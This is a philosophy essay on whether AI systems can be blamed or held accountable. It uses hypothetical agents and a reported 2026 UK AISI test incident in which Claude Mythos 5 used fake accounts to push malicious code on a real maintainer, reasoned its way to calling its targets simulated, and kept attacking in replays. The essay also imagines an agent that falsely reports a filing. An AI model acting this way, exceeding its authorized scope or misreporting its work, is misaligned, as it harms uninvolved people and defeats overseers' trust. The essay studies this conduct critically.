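They claim only that AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. To blame an agent in this sense is to judge that it is, say, ruthless, and to disapprove of what it did. Such blame involves no resentment and does not license punishment. So if their argument succeeds, it would show that the agent has a will that can be good or bad, which many people doubt, but not that the researcher's resentment is fitting.

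### What caring consists in

Altehenger and colleagues take their account of good will from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this account, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, and not because of some more basic desire. An agent is blameworthy for an action explained by its intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or by its lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good. The agent doesn't need a complete moral theory, because the relevant desires include partial ones, such as desires to relieve suffering, tell the truth or avoid killing people. A combat drone whose only desire was to kill people would show ill will, and a healthcare robot that acted on a desire to relieve suffering would show good will.

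David Shoemaker instead defines caring as a disposition to have certain emotions, so on his view a system without emotions cares about nothing. Scanlon, Smith and Talbert base the quality of a person's will on their judgments about what matters. Altehenger and colleagues set these accounts aside because they don't want to claim that AI systems have emotions or make moral judgments, though they point out that a system that did would qualify on these accounts too. The judgment-based accounts are more relevant to language models than to self-driving taxis, because a language model can produce a moral judgment whenever a user asks for one. It is hard to tell, however, whether the model holds that judgment in any sense that affects what it does.

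### Whether a machine can want anything

The next premise is that AI systems can have intrinsic desires. Altehenger and colleagues defend it by going through four theories of desire.

On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber has this disposition toward profit. A critic could object that Tesber has no beliefs, because beliefs must help to produce speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this requirement would also deny desires to infants, most animals and people with severe aphasia. The objection wouldn't apply to a language model anyway, because it produces language.

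Teleofunctionalists think a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour. Evolution or learning gives animals such states, and most teleofunctionalists would accept that a designer can give them to a machine.

Arpaly and Schroeder hold a reward theory of desire. Suppose Louis is learning to dance with Ella, and she smiles when he steps back at the right moment. Seeing her smile triggers a learning signal that makes him more likely to step back then next time. On the reward theory, Louis desires smiles because his learning system works this way. Many AI systems learn through reward, and Tesber could learn from profit as Louis learns from smiles.

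On the theory of desire least favourable to machines, desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. Altehenger and colleagues say only that we cannot rule out that Tesber has feelings, because nobody has established which physical or functional properties produce them.

The reward theory fits Tesber better than it fits the grant agent. Developers train language models with rewards, but the reward usually comes from a separate grader rather than from the model's own representation of success. Developers also normally stop changing the model's weights before users get it. A deployed model is therefore like Louis after he has lost the ability to learn from smiles, and the reward theory leaves it unclear whether he would still want smiles. The functionalist theories don't have this problem, but they require evidence of what the agent is disposed to do in a range of situations, whereas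 Altehenger and colleagues could stipulate what Tesber wants.

### Explaining an act by a missing desire

Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people, but this makes it blameworthy only if the missing desire explains what it did. Arpaly and Schroeder point out that crops can fail because the rains did not come, but nobody would say they failed because aliens did not bring eternal life to Earth. The difference is that the rains could easily have come. Similarly, Tesber's programmer could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have learned one, and then it would have stopped.

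Altehenger and colleagues use this condition to answer the objection that their account makes too many agents blameworthy. Toddlers and rattlesnakes also want things without wanting what is right. But biology prevents them from acquiring sophisticated moral desires, so the lack of those desires doesn't explain their behaviour in the way the condition requires.

This answer has awkward results. A psychopath born incapable of concern for others could not easily have cared about them either, yet Altehenger and colleagues appeal to philosophers who think psychopaths can be blameworthy in this sense. The condition also makes a machine's blameworthiness depend on how easily an engineer could have built it differently, which seems to be a fact about the engineer. As a fallback, they accept that toddlers and some animals may be blameworthy in the attributability sense, which is more plausible than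 it sounds. People call a dog vicious and disapprove of its biting without thinking it owes anyone an apology. But if Tesber's blameworthiness is like the dog's, it does very little to support resentment.

The argument can be applied to the grant agent with little change. If its developer could easily have trained it to report failures, and it would then have told the researcher the truth, the lack of a desire to tell the truth can explain its false report. A false confirmation from the funder's website would still excuse the agent, because the missing desire would no longer explain the report.

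### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Keshet accepts that people can judge these replies correct or incorrect, but thinks responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments. To make commitments, an agent must have what Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.

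Intentionality is the property of being about something, and it is intrinsic when a state means something to whoever is in that state. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken. Keshet considers language models to be like the thermometer in this respect. On this view, the grant agent's promise to file by Friday was a string of words that the researcher relied on, and the agent did not commit itself to anything.

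Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but this doesn't show that a system that uses randomness makes no choices. Developers can remove the randomness by having the model always pick the most probable token, and nobody would think this turned it into an agent or stopped it from being one. The more important question is why some replies are much more probable than others. If the grant agent would have written its false report in ninety-nine runs out of a hundred, chance explains little about the report.

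Keshet's account of training also leaves out an important step, reinforcement learning. Keshet describes models learning to predict human text and says that sampling plays no part in training. But developers now usually add a stage in which a model generates its own attempts at a task and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A system could plausibly acquire goals this way, at least on the functionalist theories. Keshet would probably answer that the result is still statistical selection, having said the same of models that write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. A description of statistical selection doesn't mention reasons, but neither does a description of neurons firing, and Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realized. Keshet therefore has to show why this particular mechanism could not realize it.

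Keshet relies on two older arguments for this. John Searle argued that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not understanding them, and Stevan Harnad argued that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Altehenger and colleagues find Searle's argument unconvincing and note that it is highly controversial. Harnad's argument applies less clearly to an agent that submits a form and finds out whether the server accepted it, though the agent also receives the server's answer as text.

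The two papers disagree mainly about functionalism. Altehenger and colleagues hold that a state can be a desire because of what it does. Keshet replies that even the right functional organization would not make a system's states meaningful to the system, but offers little independent argument for this.

Keshet's best evidence is behavioural. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. People are inconsistent too, but what they say they value normally has some influence on what they do. If a model's statements about right and wrong had no influence on its actions, that would be a good reason to doubt that it was committed to anything.

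### Makers' aims and played characters

Another objection is that an AI system's aims belong to its makers. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots get their goals and values from engineers, which makes them like people manipulated into acting badly. Altehenger and colleagues reply that the usual intuition is that manipulated people don't deserve harmful blame, whereas their own claim is only about attributability. If Travis is ruthless, he is ruthless whether a bad upbringing or evil neuroscientists made him so. Altehenger and colleagues also note that AI systems can learn new desires, much as people add to the ones they are born with.

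The reply works for attributability, but it doesn't settle whether the researcher can fairly resent an agent for a disposition that someone else put there. The objection also assumes that developers intend the dispositions they create, but the grant agent's developer presumably wanted it to report failures truthfully. The developer may still be at fault for selling an unreliable product, and Altehenger and colleagues allow that both the makers and the machine could be to blame.

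A related objection is that the agent is only a character. A language model can write as a nurse or as a murderer, and developers train it to write mostly as a helpful assistant. An actor who plays Iago bears no malice toward the actor who plays Othello. Likewise, the objection goes, the model bears no ill will toward the researcher, no matter what it writes to her as the assistant.

But Iago can't harm anyone outside the play. If the actor picks a spectator's pocket during the performance, the spectator will reasonably hold it against the actor. With a language model, there may be no actor with other aims behind the part. The only will may then be the one constituted by the assistant's dispositions, since they determine which forms the system files and what it tells people. A functionalist should have no trouble accepting this. The objection is stronger when the part is unstable. If a few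 words in a prompt can turn an honest agent into a liar and back again, its lie reflects the prompt more than the agent.

### The July 2026 incident

These arguments apply to a real case from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, was testing models on a hacking exercise. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

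In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept it. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

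During the run, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. When the institute first disclosed the incident in August, it did not yet know how far the model had believed this, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The model's belief matters for blame because someone who fires what he reasonably takes to be a stage pistol shows no disregard for the person he hits.

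The institute's researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation, where the model could not affect anyone (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They took the model's summary of its own earlier work, as it stood just before the model submitted the code, and added as many as sixteen pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. In some replays they let the model carry on with its task, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

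With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued with the task, the edits did not change how often it attacked. Even with all sixteen edits, it continued in all 25 runs, where continuing includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

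Six of the seven models in the comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly in part because it suspected that the researchers were testing its alignment. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, including Mythos 5.

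Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. They identified fifteen kinds of invalid justification, which Mythos 5 used more than any other model they tested. For example, it cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which is common among human programmers. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. This argument is circular because it assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Every invalid justification supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the motivation was probably to complete the task.

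### Ill will, disregard or exemption

Nothing in these findings suggests that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt the maintainer for its own sake. It carried out the attack to get the data, just as Travis ran the man over for profit. If the model's will was at fault, the fault was disregard for the maintainer.

Ignorance is the obvious excuse, but it is much stronger in four other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes these tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after their instructions had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5, by contrast, reached its false conclusion through its own bad reasoning, and ignorance of that kind rarely excuses people. If a hunter has been told that there are walkers in the wood, but is so eager for a deer that he talks himself into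 seeing one, his sincere belief does little to excuse him. The institute has said that its own design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, as The Record reported. That means it shares the blame, but it doesn't excuse the model, if the model can be blamed at all.

The correct answers and the attacks came from separate replays, so the answers show that the model could draw the right conclusion from the information it had, but not that it did so while attacking. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with attacks, depending on the model. But failing to think about other people is an ordinary form of disregard, like that of a driver who knows there is a school on his route and never considers the children.

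Sixteen pieces of information about the maintainer and the setting did not change the attack rate, but adding an explicit instruction reduced it from 25 of 25 runs to three. This contrast is the most telling result, because a system that cared about not harming strangers should have responded to the information. On the desire-based account, Mythos 5 seems to have had something like a desire to complete its task and follow instructions, and too little desire to avoid harming people. The evidence is limited because the instruction was also the clearest statement that the attack was out of scope, and because the maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so a model that suspected this would have been right. The researchers think such suspicions did not significantly affect their main findings about Mythos 5.

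The account also requires that the model could easily have had the missing desire. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5.1 might therefore show what Mythos 5 would have been like with more concern for others. But Järviniemi and colleagues warn that newer Claude models are also much better at recognizing alignment tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the successor's results are weak evidence about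 whether Mythos 5 could easily have been more caring.

Even if the conduct expressed disregard in this sense, the model might still be exempt from resentment. Wallace requires both the power to grasp moral reasons and the power to regulate one's conduct by them. Mythos 5's answers suggest that it has at least some grasp of moral reasons, but the replays cast doubt on whether it can regulate its conduct by them, at least during long and difficult tasks. The researchers suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to such tasks. Keshet could take this as confirmation that the model's moral statements do not commit it to anything.

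The model may also have the second power and not have used it. It usually stopped when the summary told it to, so it could change course in the middle of an attack. But a system can obey instructions without being able to act on moral reasons, as a well-trained dog does. Researchers would need to find out whether concern for the person harmed ever stops Mythos 5 during a long task, when no instruction does and the attack would otherwise be easy. If it sometimes does, the maintainer has grounds to think that the model disregarded people it could have taken into account. If it never does, disapproval may still be fitting, but resentment would be hard to justify.

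## Whether a target of blame must be capable of guilt

Suppose that the grant agent's false report did express disregard for the researcher, and that she writes to it: "You told me it was filed. How could you do that?" She seems to be asking something of the agent. Several philosophers think that when we blame someone, we ask them to recognize the wrong and feel guilty about it. If they are right and the agent cannot feel guilt, the researcher cannot hold it accountable, however badly it behaved.

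### The argument from address

Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, reconstructs the reasoning behind this view. In a slightly simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. To blame someone is to make a demand of them.
2. A demand makes sense only if its target can understand and accept it.
3. To accept the demand that blame makes is to feel guilty.
4. Therefore blame makes sense only if its target can feel guilt, and nobody can hold a system accountable if it is incapable of guilt.

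Macnamara prefers to say that blame addresses its target, because an address could also be an invitation or a request, but the argument is much the same.

The idea that blame is a form of address comes from Gary Watson, who called the reactive attitudes "incipient forms of communication". He used it to explain why people exempt young children from blame. A three-year-old doesn't yet understand the moral demand, so resentment toward her loses its point as a way of addressing her. The exemption can't be explained by a lack of useful effects, since scolding a three-year-old often works. Wang, in *The Communication Argument and the Pluralist Challenge*, takes Watson to require only a cognitive capacity, that of understanding a moral demand.

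Stephen Darwall explains why the target must also be able to accept the demand. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), he imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You might get him to see that you are in pain, which would give him the same reason to help that any bystander would have. Or you might demand that he get off, which gives him a reason only if you have the authority to demand it. Darwall contrasts demands with advice. I can tell you that a medicine is good for you and ask you to trust me, even if you could never see why. But if I hold you responsible for standing on my foot, I have to assume that you can recognize my demand as legitimate and hold yourself responsible for meeting it. Darwall regards guilt as part of holding oneself responsible, and says that its natural expressions are admitting fault, apologising and making amends.

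McKenna, in *Conversation and Responsibility*, compares blame to a reply in a conversation. On his account, an action's meaning depends on the quality of the agent's will, much as a remark's meaning depends on the speaker. Someone who resents the action replies to that meaning, and the agent can then apologise, justify the action or offer an excuse. According to Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, McKenna thinks that only someone who can feel resentment can be an apt target of it, because understanding what resentment demands takes the same emotional capacity. McKenna is extremely sceptical that a corporation could have this capacity.

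Watson and Darwall put little emphasis on the capacity for guilt, but Macnamara argues that their views commit them to requiring it in a target of blame. Both agree that blame seeks a sincere acknowledgement of fault, and the standard example is feeling guilty and showing it by apologising and making amends. Philosophers call a target's understanding and acceptance of blame "uptake". Macnamara reasons that someone who cannot feel guilt cannot give blame uptake, just as someone who cannot fly cannot comply with a demand to fly.

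### Blame that never reaches its target

People often resent others without telling them. The researcher could be angry at the agent for months without typing a word to it, and it would be odd to say she had been making a demand of it all that time. T. M. Scanlon objects to the argument on these grounds. He accepts that expressing blame to someone who cannot appreciate its force may be pointless, but denies that this makes the blame itself inappropriate.

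Macnamara replies that a message can exist before anyone sends it. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while still in the owner's garage, because it has content and the function of getting people to respect that content. She compares this kind of function with the heart's. The heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts' pumping is part of why hearts exist today. She thinks resentment has a similar history. It shows on people's faces and often makes wrongdoers feel guilty, which leads them to apologise and repair the damage. This holds communities together, and people who grow up in them learn to care about morality and so to feel resentment themselves. If she is right, resentment has the function of eliciting guilt even when someone hides it.

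Macnamara admits that part of this history lacks direct evidence. Psychologists have found that angry faces elicit fear and that expressions of distress often elicit sympathy, but she knows of no study showing that resentful faces elicit guilt. Even if her history is correct, it doesn't follow that resenting something that cannot feel guilt is a mistake. Macnamara herself points out that people use staplers to hold doors open. There is nothing wrong with this, even though a stapler's function is to fasten paper.

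Wang similarly objects that blame has several functions, including signaling a commitment to certain norms, as Shoemaker and Vargas argue. A target can receive that signal without being able to feel guilt, so defenders of the argument have to explain why a target must suit the function of eliciting guilt in particular. Wang compares blame to a ring, which can show that its wearer is married but can also be decorative, so nobody complains when an unmarried model wears one in a fashion show. Wang thinks the most promising way to repair the argument is to let the relevant functions of blame vary with context.

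The signalling function alone cannot make something a proper target of blame. If the researcher shouts at a jammed printer, she may signal to her office that she takes deadlines seriously, but the printer is still not responsible for anything. Wang requires the recipient of the signal to be sensitive to contextual cues, which excludes the printer but probably not a language model, since language models are very good at picking up such cues. So if Wang's approach works, the grant agent might be a suitable target for some kinds of blame, but not for the kind that seeks reconciliation.

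Defenders could also give up the claim that silent blame is a demand. *Holding others responsible* distinguishes holding someone responsible as a deep moral appraisal from holding them accountable. If silent resentment is only an appraisal, the argument can apply only to accountability. But then it gives the researcher no reason to think her silent resentment is a mistake.

The dead are a harder case for the argument because they can't respond to blame. Angela Smith gives the example of people today blaming slaveholders from before the American Civil War. She thinks this blame seeks acknowledgement from the living moral community. Macnamara replies that blame is like an open letter, addressed to one person but also meant for the public. She accepts that blaming the dead fails as address. She suggests that it seems appropriate because it accurately represents someone who did wrong while alive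 and still capable of guilt.

This reply concedes that blaming a dead slaveholder is fitting if the blame represents him accurately, even though he will never answer. By the same reasoning, if the grant agent's false report expressed disregard, the researcher's resentment would be fitting whether or not the agent can feel guilt. Defenders can point out that the slaveholder could have felt guilty when he acted, whereas the agent never could. But this difference affects whether resentment is accurate only if something that has never been capable of guilt cannot show ill will. Macnamara reports that McKenna holds a view of this kind, on which blaming someone without moral competence always misrepresents them as having shown the relevant ill will. This claim about the nature of ill will needs support beyond the idea that blame is a form of address.

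### The unmoved slaveholder

Other cases suggest that blame can be appropriate even when its target is alive and rejects it. Shoemaker describes a seventeenth-century American slaveholder whose slave blames him angrily. The slaveholder is unmoved and even amused, because he doesn't see the slave's interests as giving him any reason to act differently. The slave's blame still seems perfectly apt. Matthew Talbert makes a similar point about prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who condemned their murderers. He thinks their condemnation had a point even when it didn't move the guards, and that it would be strange if it were appropriate only because of the remote possibility of a last-minute conversion. Protest theories of blame explain both cases easily, because a victim can protest a wrong whether or not the wrongdoer listens.

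Watson replies that people who will not respond to blame differ importantly from people who cannot. Occasionally a Nazi or a white supremacist returns to the moral point of view. Watson thinks this is possible because such people already had some moral concern, even if it extended only to certain people or values. A slaveholder, for example, might feel terrible about cheating his own brother. Psychopaths, as Watson understands them, have no such concern.

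Macnamara argues that blaming a psychopath goes wrong because it puts him in a role he cannot occupy. His failure to respond can't be the reason, since the slaveholder also fails to respond. She borrows J. L. Austin's example of someone promising a donkey a carrot. Even if the donkey gets the carrot, no one can make a promise to a donkey. Macnamara thinks the camp guards are eligible for the role of receiving blame but perform it badly, whereas someone incapable of uptake is not eligible for it.

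This distinction makes the argument consistent with the slaveholder case, but it doesn't show that a target of blame must be capable of guilt. Macnamara acknowledges that a full defence would need a theory of what makes someone eligible for a role, and offers only preliminary points. Suppose instead that the slaveholder was born incapable of guilt and the slave has no way of knowing this. It is hard to believe that the slave's anger would then be as misplaced as a promise to a donkey, because the slaveholder still treats him as property and laughs when he objects.

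A defender could say that the slave's anger remains understandable and his protest justified, and that only his demand for acknowledgement is mistaken. That may be correct, but then learning the truth about the slaveholder would change little. The slave would have a reason to stop waiting for the slaveholder to feel guilty, but not to stop holding his conduct against him. The same would be true of the researcher if she learned that the grant agent could not feel guilt, provided that the agent has a will capable of showing disregard. The slaveholder obviously has such a will, but whether the agent does is disputed.

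The grant agent is also likely to react to blame very differently from the slaveholder. The slaveholder could acknowledge what he did but refuses to, while a typical AI assistant will readily admit fault and may not be capable of meaning it. In *Addressed Blame and Hostility*, De Mesel (2020) attributes to Benjamin Bagley a dilemma that this difference makes especially relevant. If an offender could come to appreciate the demand through sound reasoning from motives he already has, his offence was a mistake in reasoning and hostility seems unnecessary. If he could not, addressing the demand to him is futile. An angry message may sometimes get through to a person when a calm one would not. If the agent responds the same way to both, the researcher has little reason to send the angry one. But this affects only how she should express her blame, and her resentment could still be fitting.

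### Admitting fault without guilt

The argument also assumes that accepting blame means feeling guilty. Suppose a builder goes home early and leaves a customer's roof open on the night of a storm. The next morning he tells her that he had no right to take that risk with her house. He pays for all the damage and doesn't leave a roof uncovered again, but he never feels bad about what he did. He has given her much of what people want when they blame someone, and it seems wrong to say that he has not accepted her blame at all.

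Macnamara's account of messages leaves room for this possibility. She says that people can take up a message's content by believing it, acting on it or responding emotionally, depending on the kind of message. The customer's resentment represents the builder as having done wrong, and the builder believes that he did. Macnamara thinks resentment calls for an emotional response because guilt is a way of appreciating the force and significance of one's wrongdoing. But she also says that an opponent might argue that blame seeks a kind of uptake that does not require moral competence. She considers this one of the most promising remaining objections, and does not try to answer it.

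One could reply that the builder's apology isn't sincere enough. Shoemaker argues that angry blame seeks remorse, and that admissions and repairs matter mainly as signs of it. If he is right, the customer may have a reason not to forgive the builder. But people often withhold forgiveness from someone who was a proper target of blame, so this doesn't show that she was wrong to blame him.

The builder may instead have changed his behaviour without accepting that the customer had any right to complain. Darwall describes a man who takes great care never to step on anyone's feet but denies that anyone has the authority to demand this of him. If the builder is like this man, he has failed to accept something important, the customer's authority, but he could accept it without feeling any pain. Darwall says that guilt is part of holding oneself responsible, which leaves open how much of the rest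 someone could do without guilt.

The best case for requiring guilt is Russell's (2004) argument, in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*, that people who cannot feel moral emotions are worse at recognizing moral reasons and acting on them. This argument doesn't depend on the idea of address. Russell first describes Jill, who has never felt fear. She is intelligent and can identify and discuss dangerous situations, but danger does not stand out to her as it does to other people. Jack lacks moral emotions in the same way. He can follow moral rules and predict what will happen if he breaks them, but he can only "parrot" guilt or indignation. He avoids wrongdoing to escape punishment and other people's hostility. Blame that a normal person thinks is fair troubles her because she accepts the norm she violated, and Jack lacks this internal check.

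Russell directs this argument against Wallace, whose requirements for responsibility do not include moral emotions. On Wallace's view, someone could be responsible without being able to hold anyone responsible, including themselves. Russell finds this asymmetry puzzling. He thinks Wallace's own requirements give a reason to add moral emotions, because without them Jack's capacity to control his behaviour by moral reasons is impaired.

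Russell's conclusion is weaker than that of the argument from address. He holds that Jack is less than fully responsible, but he does not class Jack with infants and animals, because Jack understands moral rules and what people expect of him. If the grant agent is like Jack, the researcher should blame it less than she would blame a person who told her the same lie, but she need not exempt it from blame altogether, as she would a faulty printer.

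It is also unclear how far Russell's argument applies beyond human beings. People plausibly need moral emotions to notice moral considerations and take them seriously, and Russell uses psychopaths to show what can happen when those emotions are missing. But fear of punishment and painful guilt are not the only motives for behaving well. The builder might cover roofs simply because he thinks he owes it to his customers. If Jill took up climbing, wanted to live and followed a strict routine, she might check her ropes more reliably than a frightened climber. An AI system might likewise have some other mechanism that makes it notice when it is wronging someone and stop.

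In the replays of the July 2026 incident, an explicit instruction did far more to stop Claude Mythos 5 than information about the person it would harm. Jack might behave in roughly the same way, and this gives some reason to doubt that current models have a reliable mechanism of this kind. It doesn't show that a lack of guilt caused the problem, since people who are capable of guilt also do things they know are wrong.

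I think the argument from address supports a weaker requirement on targets of blame than its defenders want. To hold someone accountable in the way these philosophers describe, we have to assume that they can recognize a demand as one that others are entitled to make, and that this recognition can affect what they do. Humans usually do this partly by feeling guilty, but the argument does not show that every possible agent must do it the same way.

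### Weak and strong AI

In *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2021), Smith and Vickers apply Strawson's account to AI. They distinguish between weak AI, which successfully imitates human behaviour but has no will or inner life, and strong AI, which behaves indistinguishably from normal agents and also has an inner life. They conclude that weak AI is never morally responsible, while strong AI may be if it has the right emotional capacities. At the time, they expected strong AI to be a long way off.

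Smith and Vickers require a responsible agent to have three capacities: to feel the reactive attitudes, to understand other people's as demands for a certain kind of treatment, and to respond to them. They adopt Hieronymi's view that the relevant capacities are those that are statistically ordinary in the actual moral community. They also require that members of that community be disposed to react to the AI with resentment and similar attitudes. That disposition is not enough by itself, because someone might resent a coffee table after banging a knee on it. They think resenting weak AI would be the same kind of mistake, however convincingly it responded.

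Their conclusion about weak AI follows almost immediately from how they define it, because a system with no will cannot express ill will through its actions. The difficult cases are systems that fit neither definition. Tesber, the self-driving taxi that ran a man over for profit, might have desires, and therefore a will of some kind, but no emotions. Another system might feel guilt but behave so differently from humans that nobody would mistake it for one. We cannot use the distinction between weak and strong AI to decide what to say about either system.

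Smith and Vickers consider the objection that weak AI might become so common that its capacities would count as statistically ordinary. They reply that if the proportion of children suddenly rose, people would not start treating children as full members of the moral community. This seems right, but it favours Russell's view that incapacity, rather than abnormality, exempts people. Emotional capacities would then matter because of what they enable an agent to do, and we would need an argument like the one about Jack to show that an agent could not do those things without them.

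They also discuss how anyone could tell whether an AI has the required emotions. They point out that we can't observe other people's emotions directly either, yet we still hold them responsible. For AI they recommend a stricter standard, taken from research on octopuses, under which we should attribute a human-like capacity only when nothing else can explain the behaviour. A language model's training data includes an enormous number of human apologies, so imitation is nearly always another possible explanation for the apologies it writes, and evidence that it feels guilt would have to come from something else.

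### What the grant agent's apology would settle

Suppose the agent replies to the researcher within a few seconds. It writes that it told her the application had been submitted when it had not, that she missed the deadline because she relied on it, that this was wrong, and that it is sorry.

The apology would be of some use to her because it confirms her account, and she could forward it to the funder when she asks for an extension. It is also some evidence that the agent can identify what it did wrong and whom it harmed. This bears on Watson's requirement that a target understand the demand, but the evidence is weak because the agent could have produced a standard apology without understanding much about the situation.

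The researcher could find out more by falsely accusing the agent, for example of deleting a budget spreadsheet that its records show she deleted herself. If it apologises just as warmly, its apologies probably depend on whether she is upset rather than on whether it was at fault. McKenna's comparison with conversation suggests that this matters because someone who is blamed can offer a justification or an excuse as well as an apology. An agent that apologises for anything it is accused of is not really responding to the accusation.

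Its later behaviour would be better evidence than anything in the apology. If another upload fails on a Friday evening a month later and the agent tells her immediately, without being asked, that suggests it now treats accurate reporting as something it has to do. But a developer might have added a rule requiring it to report failed uploads, in which case the improvement would not show that it had accepted her complaint. She could learn more by seeing whether it also admits mistakes that no such rule covers, even when it has no reason to expect her to find out.

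If the agent did well on all these tests, she would have good evidence that it could recognize her demand and act on it, as the builder did with his customer's. She still would not know whether it felt guilty, so if accepting blame consists in feeling guilt, she would not know whether it had accepted hers. If the weaker requirement is correct, she could reasonably think she had held it accountable.

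The results would be easier to interpret if the agent did badly. An agent that apologises for everything and keeps filing false reports has not accepted the researcher's demand on any of these accounts. It might be unable to accept it, in which case the argument from address would give her a reason to stop demanding that it acknowledge the wrong. If the false report was typical of the agent, she could still judge it dishonest and decide to file her next application herself. That judgment would be blame in the attributability sense, which demands nothing of its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this sense with what Watson calls the "aretaic perspective".

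## Whether the felt quality of the emotions matters

Suppose the grant agent passed every test the researcher could set it but felt nothing. It would lack phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. It could still have access consciousness, which means that its systems for reasoning, reporting and acting can all draw on the same information.

An AI's lack of feeling might matter for three reasons. An agent that feels nothing may be unable to understand what is bad about a wrong. It may understand this but have no motivation to avoid the wrong. Or it may understand the wrong and be able to avoid it, but still not deserve blame for committing it. Critics of machine responsibility often make all three claims together, although an argument for one may not support the others.

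### The zombie argument

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argues that responsibility does not require phenomenal consciousness at all. He argues from philosophical zombies: one that stubs its toe swears and hops about just as a person would, but nothing hurts. Madva reconstructs the argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Zombies have no phenomenal consciousness.
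2. Zombies can do everything that people can do.
3. People can do whatever is enough for moral responsibility, such as weighing reasons and controlling themselves.
4. Therefore zombies can do whatever is enough for moral responsibility.
5. Therefore moral responsibility does not require phenomenal consciousness.

Levy concludes that access consciousness is the only kind of consciousness that responsibility requires. He doubts that anyone is ever responsible for anything, for reasons to do with luck, so his argument is about what responsibility would require if it existed.

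Madva replies that the second step assumes what Levy has to prove. On a view like Strawson's, resentment and guilt are partly matters of feeling. A zombie could then shout "I'll never forgive you" without resenting anyone, so people can do at least one thing that it cannot. Madva suggests that Levy may have overlooked this because his examples of phenomenal consciousness, such as the redness of a tomato and the taste of wine, have little to do with morality. Levy says elsewhere that the responsibility he has in mind depends on whether reactive attitudes are appropriate, so he would have to deny that those attitudes essentially involve feeling.

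Levy's argument needs a single sense of "do" that makes two claims true: that zombies can do everything people can do, and that responsibility requires only things people can do. If "do" covers only behaviour and the information processing behind it, the first claim is true by definition, but responsibility might also depend on something else. If it also covers feeling resentment, the second claim is true, but the first is false because zombies feel nothing. Only someone who already thinks feeling is irrelevant to responsibility will agree that one sense makes both claims true.

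None of this shows that Levy's conclusion is false. Madva admits that his own side relies on intuition too. Levy thinks phenomenal consciousness cannot matter because it makes no difference. A follower of Strawson starts from the belief that it obviously matters and concludes that it must make a difference.

Madva denies that zombies have the standing to blame people, and he also considers them as targets of blame. He thinks anyone who knew for certain that a zombie felt nothing would find it almost impossible to praise or blame it wholeheartedly. He could still tell a zombie that he was proud of it, to encourage it to do the same again, but he doubts that this would be real praise. People who met a zombie would probably distrust the scientist who told them what it was sooner than stop resenting it. But if they could establish conclusively that it was a zombie, Madva thinks they should take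 the objective attitude toward it and use praise and blame only to keep it in line.

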